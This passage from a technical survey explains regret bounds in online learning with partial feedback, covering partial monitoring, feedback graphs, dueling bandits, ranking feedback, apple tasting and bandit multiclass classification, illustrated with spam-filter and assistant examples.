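Bartók and colleagues had classified almost all finite games by 2014. They left out some "degenerate" games, in which some action is never the single best choice but may still provide information. The filter with c = 0.5 is such a game, since asking is optimal only when exactly half the mail is spam, and guessing is then just as good. Lattimore and Szepesvári showed that this game is easy too. Their bound for easy games included a logarithmic factor in T, which *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) removed. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) finds the same √T, T^(2/3) and T classes, up to logarithms, for games with linear losses.

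### Why bought information costs T^(2/3)

Suppose the filter with c = 0.8 asks about the first n messages and then settles on delivering or blocking. Counting each question as a cost of about 1, it pays n for information. Its estimate of the share of spam is off by about 1/√n, so it may choose the wrong action and lose about that much in each later round. The total is roughly

n + T/√n,

which is smallest at n = (T/2)^(2/3), where both terms are of order T^(2/3). For 10,000 messages, the filter should ask about 292 questions, and the total is about 877, or 0.088 per message. For a million messages, it should ask about 6,300, and the total is about 18,900, or 0.019 per message. To cut the average regret to a tenth, a learner with regret of order T^(2/3) needs 1,000 times as many rounds, while one with regret of order √T needs 100 times as many.

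Asking all the questions at the start works only if the mail doesn't change. An adversary could send one kind of mail for the first 292 messages and another kind afterwards. The filter therefore has to spread its questions at random over all rounds. If it asks with probability γ in each round, its importance-weighted estimates have a variance of order 1/γ. Leaving out constants, the Hedge argument then gives

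regret ≤ γT + (ln K)/η + ηT/γ.

The best learning rate η makes each of the last two terms about √(T ln K / γ). Setting γ = (ln K / T)^(1/3) balances these with the loss from asking, which gives regret of order (ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

No schedule can lower the exponent below 2/3. If the share of spam is either ½ − ε or ½ + ε, the filter needs about 1/ε² answers to tell which, and getting each answer adds about 0.3 more to its loss than guessing would. With far fewer answers, it will often choose the wrong action in one of the two cases and lose an amount of order εT. When ε = T^(−1/3), both losses are of order T^(2/3).

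This construction fails when c is 0.3, because asking is then the best action whenever about half the mail is spam. The adversary has to set the share of spam near 0.3 instead, say at 0.3 − ε or 0.3 + ε. The filter still needs about 1/ε² answers, but asking for each one adds at most ε more expected loss than delivering, so the total extra loss is about 1/ε. The worst ε is 1/√T, which gives a regret of order √T.

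### When one action reveals the losses of others

Feedback graphs describe a simpler kind of partial feedback. Each action is a node, and an arrow from action i to action j means that taking i reveals the loss of j. An arrow from an action to itself means that the learner sees its own loss when it takes that action. Bandit feedback has only these self-loops, and full feedback has every possible arrow. Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, prove that there are three cases when the learner knows the graph and T is large enough:

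- If every action either reveals its own loss or has its loss revealed by all the other actions, the graph is strongly observable and the minimax regret is of order √(αT), up to logarithms. Here α is the size of the largest set of actions with no arrows between them.
- If some action fails this condition but at least one action reveals each loss, the graph is weakly observable and the minimax regret is of order δ^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithms. Here δ is the smallest number of actions that together reveal the losses of all the actions that fail the condition.
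- If no action reveals the loss of some action, the minimax regret is of order T.

The Exp3.G algorithm generalises EXP3's loss estimate by dividing each observed loss by the probability of observing it, which is the total probability of all the actions that reveal it. On a weakly observable graph, it also explores with probability of order (δ ln K / T)^(1/3), choosing at random among the δ actions that reveal the hard-to-observe losses.

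A learner can do well without ever seeing its own loss. Alon and colleagues describe a police officer who chooses one of K places to patrol each day and later receives a report of all the crimes that occurred. Criminals run away when they see the officer, so the officer never learns whether anyone had planned a crime at the chosen place. Patrolling any other place would have revealed it, and the regret over T days is at most 5√(T ln K), the same order as with full feedback.

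In other cases, losing a single observation makes the regret grow faster with T. Suppose the assistant sees a rating for whichever style it uses and can also run a survey in which the user rates every style. Its minimax regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithms. If the user stops rating one of the styles outside the survey, the regret rises to order T^(2/3), because the assistant can learn about that style only by running surveys, which may add to the regret.

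In the spam filter example from the first section, the user does flag delivered spam, so delivering a message reveals the losses of both actions. This makes the graph strongly observable, which gives regret of order √T against the two fixed actions. The problem that Raman and colleagues study, where the comparison is with a whole class of rules, needs a separate treatment.

If the graph changes from round to round, the learner may also need to see it. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs* (2016) shows that an adversary can force linear regret on a learner that never sees the graphs, even if every graph is strongly observable. If the losses are independent random draws, such a learner can achieve regret of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, as long as every graph is observable. Random losses can also make weakly observable graphs easier than the worst case,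 and *Nearly Linear-Time Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Weakly Observable Graph Bandits* (2026) gives a fast algorithm with guarantees for both random and adversarial losses.

### Users who judge only the top of a list

A search engine or recommender returns a ranked list, and users rarely rate all of it. *Online Learning to Rank with Top-k Feedback* (Chaudhuri and Tewari, 2016) gives the example of an app that ranks activities that might relieve stress. The user looks through the whole list but rates only the first item or two. The app's loss depends on the entire ranking, so it can't be calculated from those ratings.

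Suppose an app ranks three items, A, B and C, each either relevant (1) or not (0), and its loss is the sum of the positions of the relevant items. If B and C are relevant and the app ranks the items B, A, C, its loss is 1 + 3 = 4. A user who rates only the top item reveals just that B is relevant.

This game is globally observable, because the app can learn about any item by putting it first, but it isn't locally observable. The rankings A, B, C and A, C, B are neighbours, and the difference in their losses depends only on whether B and C are relevant. Both rankings put A first, so the app learns nothing about B or C from either. To compare B and C, the app has to put one of them above A, which greatly increases its loss if A is much better. The minimax regret is therefore of order T^(2/3).

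Chaudhuri and Tewari's algorithm achieves this rate by dividing the T rounds into n blocks. In each block, it puts each of the m items first in one randomly chosen round. Because the rounds are random, the ratings give an unbiased estimate of the items' average relevance over the block. A full-feedback algorithm then treats each block as a single round. Exploration adds about mn to the regret. The full-feedback algorithm has regret of order √n over the n blocks, and multiplying by the T/n rounds in each block adds about T/√n. This is the same trade-off as for the filter. The algorithm chooses a ranking by sorting slightly randomised scores, so it never has to list all m! rankings.

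Zhang and Tewari (2023) prove in *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* that, for this loss, asking for more ratings doesn't improve the T^(2/3) rate until the user rates all but one of the items. With ten items, even eight ratings per round aren't enough, because the app can't compare the items in the last two places without moving one of them up. The same holds for discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a common measure in which a relevant item earns 1 in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.5 in third, and so on.

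The choice of measure can matter more than the number of ratings. Precision@n counts the relevant items among the top n and ignores their order. Its minimax regret is of order √T even if the user rates only one item, because the app can move any of its top n items into first place without changing its score, and so can test close candidates without adding regret.

Chaudhuri and Tewari prove that for some other measures, including normalised DCG, average precision and AUC (area under the curve), regret is linear if the user rates only the top item, which makes learning impossible. Normalised DCG divides each round's DCG by the highest DCG possible in that round. The divisor is 1 if one item is relevant and 1.63 if two are, so an item counts for more when it is the only relevant one.

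Imagine two worlds. In the first, only A is relevant in a random half of the rounds, and B and C are relevant in the other half. In the second, only B is relevant in a random half, and A and C are relevant in the rest. Putting A first is best in one world, and putting B first is best in the other. But every item is relevant half the time in both worlds, so whichever item the app puts first, the rating is equally likely to be good or bad. The app would need to know which items are relevant together, and one rating per round can't reveal that.

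### Users who only compare

Many people find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to score one. In a dueling bandit, the learner shows two items and observes only which one the user prefers. In *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020), an adversary freely sets, before the first round, the probability that each item beats each other item in every round. These preferences may be cyclic, with A usually beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, and they may change completely from one round to the next. The reported winner is always genuine, whereas models with corruption budgets allow some comparisons to be falsified.

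With such preferences there may be no item that beats all the others, so Saha and colleagues use the Borda score, an item's probability of beating another item chosen at random. Regret is the difference between the score of the best fixed item and the average score of the two items shown. They prove that the minimax regret is of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

The lower bound shows why comparisons are less informative than ratings here. Half of the items are good and half are bad. Two items from the same half are evenly matched, and a good item beats a bad one with probability 0.9, except for one special good item, which wins with probability 0.9 + ε. Comparing two good items reveals nothing about which is the special one, so the learner has to match good items against bad ones. Each such match adds about 0.2 to its regret, because the Borda scores are about 0.7 and 0.3.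 The learner needs about K/ε² of these matches to find the special item, and if it doesn't find it, its regret is of order εT. At ε = (K/T)^(1/3), the regret is of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3) in both cases.

The matching algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, draws both items independently from the same distribution q, with some uniform exploration. If item i beats item j, the estimated score of i is 1/(K q(i) q(j)), and otherwise it is 0. Dividing by q(j) corrects for the learner's non-uniform choice of opponents. Its expected regret is at most 6(K ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3), which for ten items and a million rounds is about 0.17 per round.

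Other versions of the problem have the same exponent on T. In Gajane's *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits*, the user picks a favourite from several items, and the lower bound is still of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3). *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes items by d numerical features and obtains a bound of order d^(2/3) T^(2/3), which depends on the number of features instead of the number of items.

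In *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025) let the pair shown affect what the user wants next. An informative but poor pair can then harm the rest of the session as well as the current round. In sessions of H steps, this multiplies the minimax regret by H^(1/3), which is a factor of two when H = 8.

The rate improves to √(KT) if the same item, called a Condorcet winner, has at least an even chance of beating each other item in every round. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) proves a regret bound of 8√(KT) + 2 when the user picks a favourite from several slots. The learner fills all the slots with copies of two items, so the user's choice compares those two. For ten items and a million rounds, the bound is about 0.025 per round. Regret here depends on how often the Condorcet winner would beat the items shown, not on Borda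 scores.

The assumption is strong for an adversarial model, because however the preferences change, the winner can never become more likely to lose a comparison than to win it. Saha and colleagues rejected it for that reason. Akash and colleagues also point out that a widely used dataset of web search results has no Condorcet winner. Without one, their bound is again of order T^(2/3).

### Users who rank by how much they benefit

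Borda regret depends only on how often items win. If an assistant should instead maximise the benefit to the user, the margin of each win also matters. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. One application is choosing a language model for each of a user's queries. In every round, the adversary chooses a numerical utility for each action. The learner sees only a ranking of the actions but has to achieve low regret on the utilities.

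If users rank actions by their utilities in the current round, sublinear regret is impossible in general, even with only two actions, both ranked every round. Suppose users rank detailed answers above brief ones in a random two-thirds of the rounds. In one world, detailed answers are better by 0.1 in those rounds and worse by 1 in the rest, so brief answers are better by about 0.27 on average. In another world, detailed answers are better by 1 in those rounds and worse by 0.1 in the rest, so they are better by about 0.63 on average. The rankings are the same in both worlds, so any learner has linear regret in at least one of them.

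Users who sometimes rank the worse action first can be more informative than users who never do. Liu and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, in which an action that is better than another by g ranks above it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−g/τ)), where the temperature τ measures how noisy the rankings are. At τ = 0.5, an action that is better by 0.1 ranks higher about 55% of the time, and one that is better by 1 ranks higher about 88% of the time, so the learner can estimate the size of an advantage from how often an action ranks higher. If τ is close to 0, the better action almost always ranks higher, and the learner can't tell how much better it is. If τ is very large, every ranking is close to a coin toss.

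Estimating a frequency takes many rounds, and an adversary can change the utilities in the meantime. Liu and colleagues prove that linear regret is unavoidable for any τ up to 0.1 if the utilities can change without limit. They obtain sublinear regret if τ is constant and V, the total change in the utilities over all rounds, is sublinear. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is then that of an ordinary full-feedback algorithm plus a term of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3) if the feedback ranks every action, or V^(1/5) T^(4/5) if it ranks only the actions shown.

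A long-term user might instead rank actions by their average utility so far. This average changes by at most 2/t in round t, however much the utilities change, so the learner has time to estimate it. If the user ranks every action and τ is constant, the learner achieves sublinear regret with no limit on how the utilities change. Balancing the terms in the bound gives a rate of about T^(5/6). If the user ranks only the actions shown, each average covers only the rounds in which that action appeared, and the guarantee again requires the utilities to change slowly.

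| Basis of the ranking | Actions ranked | Sufficient for sublinear regret, with constant τ | Linear regret unavoidable in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current utility | All | V is sublinear | τ ≤ 0.1 |
| Current utility | Only those shown | V is sublinear | τ ≤ 0.1 |
| Average utility so far | All | No further condition | τ of order 1/(T log T) or less, up to logarithms |
| Average utility so far | Only those shown | V grows more slowly than T^(1/3) | τ of order 1/log T or less |

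## Classifying when the true label is often hidden

A useful spam filter has to do well compared with the best rule in a class, not just compared with always delivering or always blocking. The class may be infinite, and the adversary chooses which messages arrive.

If good mail is positive and spam is negative, delivering spam is a false positive and blocking good mail is a false negative. One-sided feedback reveals the filter's false positives but not its false negatives.

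### Delivering some blocked mail at random

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, who first studied apple tasting, found a way to turn a full-feedback learner into one that copes with one-sided feedback. Take a deterministic base learner that would make at most M₊ false positives and M₋ false negatives if it saw every label. In each of the T rounds, the filter does the following:

1. It asks the base learner for a verdict on the message.
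2. If the verdict is "deliver", it delivers the message. If the verdict is "block", it still delivers the message with probability √(M₋/T), and otherwise blocks it.
3. If it delivered the message, it passes the true label to the base learner. If it blocked the message, it leaves the base learner as it was, as if the message had never arrived.

In the realizable setting, where some rule in the class fits all the labels, the expected number of mistakes is at most

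M₊ + 2√(T·M₋).

The proof, which Raman and colleagues restate, counts three kinds of mistake. First, the base learner may classify spam as good mail. The filter then delivers the message, which reveals the error, so this happens at most M₊ times. Second, the random deliveries may let in spam, but there are at most T·√(M₋/T) = √(T·M₋) of them on average. Third, the filter may block good mail. When the base learner classifies a good message as spam, the filter still delivers it with probability √(M₋/T), which reveals a false negative. At most M₋ false negatives can be revealed, and each takes about √(T/M₋) misclassified good messages, so the filter blocks at most about √(T·M₋) good messages on average. Raising the delivery probability would block less good mail but let in more spam.

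For example, suppose exactly one sender is legitimate and all the others, possibly infinitely many, send only spam. Each rule in this class names one legitimate sender, so the class is called the singletons. The base learner blocks everything until it sees a legitimate message, then delivers only that sender's mail. It never delivers spam and needs to see only one false negative, so M₊ = 0 and M₋ = 1. Over 10,000 messages, the filter delivers 1% of the mail it would otherwise block and makes at most 2√10,000 = 200 mistakes on average.

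In the reverse case, exactly one sender is a spammer and all the others are legitimate. The filter can deliver everything until the first spam arrives, then block that sender. It makes one mistake, however many messages it handles.

The singletons are harder. Suppose 100 senders each send 100 messages in a row, and the adversary knows the filter's algorithm. For each sender, the adversary calculates the probability that the filter will deliver at least one of the 100 messages, given that all earlier senders were spammers. If this probability is below one half for some sender, the adversary makes that sender the good one. The filter then blocks all 100 good messages with probability above one half, so it makes at least 50 expected mistakes. If the probability is at least one half for every sender, the adversary makes them all spammers, and the filter delivers at least 50 spam messages in expectation.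 The adversary can therefore force any filter to make at least 50 expected mistakes in 10,000 rounds, while the conversion guarantees at most 200.

### Littlestone dimension and effective width

With full feedback, the singletons and the flipped class are equally easy. The usual measure of difficulty in that setting is the Littlestone dimension, L. It is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every node is a message with two branches, "spam" and "good", and the labels along every path from the root to a leaf match some rule in the class. An adversary can force a deterministic learner to make L mistakes by following this tree down and always taking the branch that the learner did not predict. Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more than L mistakes, because it predicts whichever label would leave the remaining rules with the larger dimension, so every mistake lowers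 the dimension.

Both classes have L = 1. With full feedback, the learner can identify the exceptional sender after one mistake about that sender. L is symmetric in the two labels, so it doesn't account for the difference under one-sided feedback, where the learner makes a single mistake on one class and about √T on the other.

Raman and colleagues capture the difference with apple trees. An apple tree of width w and depth d is a complete tree of depth d, trimmed so that each path stops once it has taken the "good" branch w times. Let AL_w be the depth of the deepest apple tree of width w in which every path matches some rule. The effective width W is the smallest w for which AL_w is finite.

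If AL_w is infinite, an adversary can present one message after another that might be good, reveal each time that it was spam, and still have w good messages in reserve. The filter must either deliver a lot of spam to keep checking or stop checking and miss the good messages. W − 1 is the largest number of good messages that the adversary can hold back indefinitely.

For the singletons, an apple tree of width 1 can list senders 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Each path stops at the first good sender, and every path has a rule that matches it, so AL₁ is infinite. A tree of width 2 and depth 2 would require a rule with two good senders, and the class has none, so W = 2. In the flipped class, no rule has two spammers, so even a tree of width 1 can't be deeper than 1, and W = 1.

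Raman and colleagues prove that the expected number of mistakes of the best randomised learner lies between

⅛ · min{max{√((W − 1)T), L}, T} and AL_W + 2√((W − 1)T).

The upper bound comes from applying the conversion of Helmbold, Littlestone and Long to a base learner that makes at most W − 1 false negatives and AL_W false positives. The base learner tracks a width that starts at W. It predicts "good" only if finding out that the message is spam would reduce the depth of the deepest tree that the remaining rules can fill at the current width. Each false positive therefore reduces this depth, while a false negative lowers the width by one.

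The result is three possible rates in the realizable setting:

- If W = 1, the number of mistakes stays below a constant, however large T is.
- If W is finite but at least 2, the number of mistakes is of order √T.
- If W is infinite, which happens exactly when L is infinite, the number of mistakes is of order T.

With full feedback, only the constant and linear rates occur. The following classes, each with infinitely many possible senders or scores, cover all three cases:

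| Rules in the class | L | W | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sender is good, all others are spammers | 1 | 2 | Order √T |
| One sender is a spammer, all others are good | 1 | 1 | At most 1 |
| At most k senders are good | k | k + 1 | Order √(kT) |
| Mail is good if its score is above an unknown cutoff | Infinite | Infinite | Order T |

Every finite class has W = 1. The filter can deliver any message that at least one surviving rule labels good. It then never blocks good mail, and each spam message it delivers eliminates at least one rule. This also solves the problem of the newsletter that a majority vote blocks every week, because the filter now delivers it if even one surviving rule labels it good.

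But this filter's constant bound can be large. With 1,024 rules, it may make up to 1,023 mistakes, while the majority vote makes at most ten with full feedback. For a moderate number of messages, the majority vote is a better choice, used as the base learner of the random conversion. With M₊ and M₋ both at most 10, the bound is then 10 + 2√(10T), or about 642 for 10,000 messages. The constant bound of 1,023 is smaller only after about 25,700 messages.

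### When no rule is perfect

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long left open the agnostic setting, where the labels need not fit any rule. Raman and colleagues answer that L is again the right measure. With one-sided feedback, the best possible expected regret is between √(L·T/8) and 3√(L·T·ln T). For L = 1 and T = 10,000, these bounds are about 35 and 910.

The lower bound already holds with full feedback, so hiding the labels of blocked mail raises the agnostic regret by at most a factor of order √(ln T). In the realizable setting, hiding them can raise the number of mistakes from one to about √T. With noisy labels, the contrast between the singletons and the flipped class also disappears, because both have L = 1 and regret of order √T, up to the logarithmic factor.

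The algorithm behind the upper bound, EXP4.AT, keeps exponential weights on a set of N experts, each of which gives a verdict on every message. It delivers a message with probability

(1 − η) · (share of the weight on experts that favour delivery) + η,

so it delivers every message with probability at least η, where η = √(ln N / (2T)). If it delivers, it sees the label, works out which experts were wrong, and divides their loss by the probability of delivery. If it blocks, it changes nothing. This is importance weighting again, and the expected regret against the best expert is at most 3√(T ln N).

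An infinite class doesn't come with a finite set of experts, so the learner has to construct one. Each expert runs a copy of the Standard Optimal Algorithm and has a list of at most L rounds in which it reverses the algorithm's prediction. It treats its own predictions, after any reversals, as the true labels. Whatever the best rule is, the Standard Optimal Algorithm would disagree with it at most L times, so the expert that lists exactly those rounds matches the rule on every message. There are at most T^L such lists, so ln N is at most L ln T. With L = 1 and T = 10,000, the filter delivers at least 2.1% of all mail whatever its experts recommend. Raman and colleagues ask whether a better algorithm could remove the logarithm, as is possible with full feedback.

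### Choosing the order of the messages

An adversary who controls the order of the messages can keep asking the hardest question. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, November 2026) instead considers a learner who receives all n inputs at the start and decides which to judge next. Its example is a company that reads all its job applications and then chooses whom to interview, learning from each interview which features of an application matter. The example assumes that applicants don't alter those features in response.

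Having all the messages at the start helps most with classes like the one with an unknown cutoff. When an adversary chooses the order, each new message can score between the highest known spam and the lowest known good mail, so the filter can only guess, even with full feedback. If the filter has all the messages, it can sort them by score and deliver from the top down. The first spam message it delivers shows that everything below is spam too, so it makes at most one mistake.

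Three quantities determine the rate in the realizable setting. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The star number, s, is the size of the largest set of inputs such that one rule labels them all negative and, for each input, another rule labels only that input positive. The self-directed dimension is the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes when it chooses the order and has full feedback. Every class falls into one of four cases:

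| VC dimension | Star number | Self-directed dimension | Mistakes on n inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Finite | Finite | Constant |
| Finite | Finite | Infinite | Unbounded, but at most order log n |
| Finite | Infinite | Finite or infinite | Order √n, up to logarithms |
| Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Order n |

The singletons have an infinite star number, and choosing the order hardly helps with them, because testing one sender reveals almost nothing about the others. To prove this, Devale and colleagues use d senders with d messages each. With probability 2d/(3d + 1), the adversary makes one random sender good, and otherwise all of them are spammers. A learner that is prepared to test k senders before giving up makes an expected

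(2d² + k(d − k)) / (3d + 1)

mistakes. For d = 100, this is about 66 if the learner tests nobody or is prepared to test everybody, and slightly more for anything in between. So even a learner with full control over the order makes at least 66 expected mistakes on 10,000 messages.

If the VC dimension is finite, the learner can always keep its mistakes to order √n, up to a logarithmic factor. It ignores rules that label very few of the remaining messages good, since blocking everything would do little harm if one of those were the true rule. It then delivers the message that the largest share of the other rules label good. If that message is spam, the learner can discard every rule that labeled it good. When the adversary has to fix the labels in advance, the learner can instead deliver a random sample of about √(VC·n) messages and use their labels to predict the rest. The expected number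 of mistakes is then at most 2√(VC·n) + 1, which is 201 for the singletons with n = 10,000.

The logarithmic case surprised Devale and colleagues, who had expected only three rates and had tried for a long time to prove a constant bound for every class with a finite star number. An AI model, GPT 5.6 Pro, then pointed them to a 1999 construction by Christian Kuhlmann. From it they built a counterexample, a class with star number 2 for which the number of mistakes grows at least as fast as log log n. Nobody has yet determined which rates between log log n and log n can occur.

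In the agnostic setting, the regret is of order √(VC·n) up to logarithms, so the VC dimension replaces L. The learner can achieve this with any ordering of the inputs, as long as it knows them in advance. It lists the different ways the rules label the inputs, at most about n^VC of them, and runs EXP4.AT with one expert for each.

Most of these algorithms are deterministic. A deterministic learner fails completely against an adversary who can choose losses freely, but the realizable setting restricts the adversary by requiring every label to fit some rule. A deterministic filter can therefore handle the singletons even when the adversary chooses the order. It counts the messages it has blocked from each sender and delivers one when the count reaches √T. It blocks at most √T good messages and delivers at most √T spam messages for testing. Raman and colleagues show that a version of this method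 makes at most 1 + 2√T mistakes on any class with L = 1. For general classes, Devale and colleagues report that Chase and Mehalel (2025) found a √(log T) factor gap between deterministic and randomised apple tasters.

### Many labels, and only "right" or "wrong"

Suppose the program sorts mail into ten folders and the user replies only "right" or "wrong", which is a form of bandit feedback. If the same newsletter keeps arriving, a learner that tries the folders in random order makes 4.5 mistakes on average before it finds the right one. With full feedback, it would make at most one mistake.

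Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, studied how much this kind of feedback increases mistakes in the realizable setting. For every hypothesis class, a randomised learner can limit its expected mistakes to 6k times the optimal number with full feedback, even against an adaptive adversary. For some classes, a factor of order k is unavoidable. Earlier work had shown that the factor for deterministic learners may have to be of order k log k.

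The learner behind this result runs many copies of a full-feedback algorithm. A copy stays unchanged while its predictions are compatible with the user's replies. When a prediction conflicts with a reply, the copy must have been wrong, but the learner may not know the right label, so it splits the copy into k new ones, each updated as if a different label were correct. If the original algorithm makes at most L mistakes, the learner needs at most k^L copies, and the copy that was always updated with the correct label conflicts with the replies at most L times. The learner then treats the copies as experts.

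Filmus and colleagues prove that a learner with n experts can make at most k log_k n + 2kr expected mistakes if the best expert conflicts with the replies at most r times. Here n = k^L and r = L, which gives 3kL. With ten folders and L = 3, the learner starts from up to 1,000 copies and makes at most 90 expected mistakes, however many messages arrive. The same method covers the agnostic setting, where it makes on the order of k(L + r) mistakes if the best rule conflicts with the replies r times. This is better than a regret bound of order √(kLT) when r is small and T is large. The expert algorithm is slow because it must compute the value of the remaining game in every round. Filmus and colleagues leave open whether a simpler method based on weights could match it.

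Randomising matters much more here than with full feedback, where it can at most halve the number of mistakes. Suppose a user has d·k messages. They all belong in the same main folder, which could be any of k, except for up to d that belong in the archive. If the program is deterministic, the adversary can answer "wrong" every time. Since the program makes only d·k guesses, it guesses at least one of the k possible main folders at most d times. The adversary can then declare that folder to be the main one and say that the messages for which the program guessed it belonged in the archive. All the adversary's answers are then truthful, and the program has made d·k mistakes.

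A randomised program can guess the archive half the time and otherwise pick one of the k folders at random. On average, it finds each archived message after about one mistake and the main folder after about 2k mistakes. After that, it puts everything in the main folder and makes at most d more mistakes. The expected total is at most 2(d + k), which is 400 when d = k = 100. A deterministic program can make 10,000 mistakes in the same case.

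In this example, randomising reduces the number of mistakes to roughly its square root, which is about the largest reduction possible. In general, randomising can reduce the number by a factor of order k, and Filmus and colleagues prove that the factor is never more than order k log k. The "bandit Littlestone dimension", which gives the exact number of mistakes for deterministic learners, can therefore greatly overestimate the number for randomised ones.

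With full feedback, the optimal number of mistakes is the same whether the adversary is oblivious or adaptive, because what the learner finds out doesn't depend on its random guesses. With right-or-wrong feedback, an adaptive adversary can multiply the number of mistakes by a factor of order k. The proof uses an example with k rules, each of which puts all mail in one folder, and lets the best rule conflict with the replies up to r times.

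An oblivious adversary must fix the right folders in advance. The learner can guess at random for 16(k + r) rounds, then keep choosing the folder that was right most often, starting again if that choice leads to more than r mistakes. This strategy makes at most 34(k + r) mistakes on average. An adaptive adversary can draw a new right folder at random in every round, and end the game when the learner has been right r/2 times or after kr/2 rounds. By then the learner has made at least (k − 1)r/2 mistakes on average.

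The random folders stay within the limit of r conflicts. In kr/2 rounds, the learner must have guessed some folder at most r/2 times. The rule "always this folder" conflicts with the reply "wrong" only when the learner guessed that folder, and with the reply "right" only when the learner correctly guessed a different one, which also happened at most r/2 times. In all other rounds, the learner guessed a different folder and was wrong, which is compatible with the rule whatever the right folder was. An oblivious adversary can't use this strategy because it doesn't know which folder the learner will rarely guess. With k = r = 1,000, it can force at most 68,000 expected mistakes, while the adaptive adversary can force 499,500.

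Filmus and colleagues also prove that adaptivity can multiply the learner's mistakes by at most a factor of order k log k, so the two bounds match up to a logarithmic factor. The upper bound holds for every class of rules. Because of the exceptions to the best rule, the proof of the lower bound needs a more general kind of class, which directly specifies the permitted sequences of labelled inputs. It is not known whether ordinary classes can have the same gap.

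### Several correct answers, one of them revealed

All the models so far have one right label per input. A question put to an assistant may have many acceptable answers, and rules that allow several labels lead to problems closely related to apple tasting. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) turns each apple-tasting rule into a rule that assigns a set of labels to each input, and uses this connection to test how tight its mistake bounds are. The connection works mainly in this direction, since there is no simple way to turn an apple-tasting learner into a learner for the new problem with the same mistake bound.

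*Partial Feedback Online Learning* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that cannot always tell whether its answer was right. Each round has a hidden set of acceptable answers. After answering, the learner sees one of them, chosen by the adversary. The learner's answer may still have been acceptable even if it differs from the one shown. For instance, a program may label a photograph of a dog, a cat and a horse "dog" when the only label on record is "horse".

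The usual method is to discard rules that have been wrong, but it fails here. Suppose there are two rules, "always brief" and "always detailed", and the user shows the assistant a brief answer that would have been acceptable. This doesn't show that "always detailed" was wrong, because a detailed answer may have been acceptable too.

Shao and colleagues make progress possible by assuming that the problem is set-realizable, meaning that a fixed but unknown set of rules gives exactly the acceptable answers to each question. In the photograph example, one rule might name the largest animal, another the nearest, and a third the one closest to the centre. The learner can keep a list of possible sets of rules and discard a set when none of its rules gives the revealed answer. With the rules "always brief" and "always detailed", the list starts with three sets, one for each rule alone and one containing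 both. When the user reveals a brief answer, the learner can discard the set that contains only "always detailed". Brief answers are acceptable under both remaining sets, so the assistant can answer briefly from then on and makes at most one mistake.

Shao and colleagues define the partial-feedback Littlestone dimension to measure the difficulty of a class. The definition again uses a tree of questions, here of depth T. Each branch represents an answer the learner might give and is labeled with the acceptable answer the adversary would then reveal. For every complete path, there must be a set of rules that is consistent with all the revealed answers and makes at least q of the learner's answers wrong. The dimension is the largest q for which such a tree exists. The adversary can choose the set of rules at the end of the path, so later rounds can affect which earlier answers count as mistakes.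 In the ordinary Littlestone tree, by contrast, each label is settled as soon as the learner predicts.

For deterministic learners, this dimension equals the minimax regret over T rounds, so sublinear regret is possible if and only if the dimension grows more slowly than T. A finite class of n rules has a bound that does not depend on T. With two labels, the bound is n. With more labels, Shao and colleagues prove a bound that is exponential in n, which is 637 for ten rules. Infinite classes that are easy to learn with full feedback can become impossible to learn. For example, if each rule is a sine wave with a different shift, a single observed value under full feedback leaves at most two candidates, and the learner then makes at most one more mistake. When several values may be acceptable, the adversary can keep both candidates possible and make a deterministic learner wrong in at least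 half of the rounds.

A similar dimension, whose branches stand for probability distributions over answers, gives upper and lower bounds for randomised learners. How well these learners can do depends on what the adversary sees. Suppose every positive whole number is a possible answer, all but one are acceptable in each round, and the class contains every possible rule. A learner that picks a random number from 1 to T in each round is wrong with probability at most 1/T each time, so it expects at most one mistake over T rounds. This works if the adversary knows the learner's probabilities but not the numbers it drew. An adversary who sees the draws can reveal a number the learner was unlikely to pick, wait for the draw, and later declare that the drawn number was the unacceptable one, which makes the number of mistakes linear in T.

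Set-realizability is a strong assumption because it requires the same set of rules to account for every acceptable answer. A weaker assumption is that one rule always gives an acceptable answer, while the other acceptable answers may vary freely. Shao and colleagues prove that under the weaker assumption, even a class of two rules can force linear regret.

With the rules "always brief" and "always detailed" again, the adversary can reveal in each round whichever kind of answer the assistant was less likely to give. At the end, it picks the kind the assistant favoured less often, say brief answers, and makes "always brief" the perfect rule. In the rounds where the assistant favoured detailed answers, the adversary revealed a brief one, so it can claim that only brief answers were acceptable. In the other rounds, it revealed a detailed answer, so it can claim that both kinds were acceptable.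 The assistant was therefore wrong with probability at least one half in at least half of the rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, it makes at least 2,500 expected mistakes, compared with at most one for the same two rules in the set-realizable case.

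## Users who react to what the learner did before

When users react to the learner's past actions, ordinary regret can be misleading because it compares the learner with a fixed action as if users would have behaved the same way had the learner played that action throughout.

Suppose detailed answers tire a user, who gives a thumbs down to any answer that follows a detailed one and a thumbs up to any answer that follows a brief one. Over 10,000 rounds, an assistant that always answers in detail gets one thumbs up and then 9,999 thumbs down, while one that always answers briefly gets no thumbs down. The first assistant's ordinary regret is still 0, because in each of those 9,999 rounds the tired user would have rejected a brief answer too.

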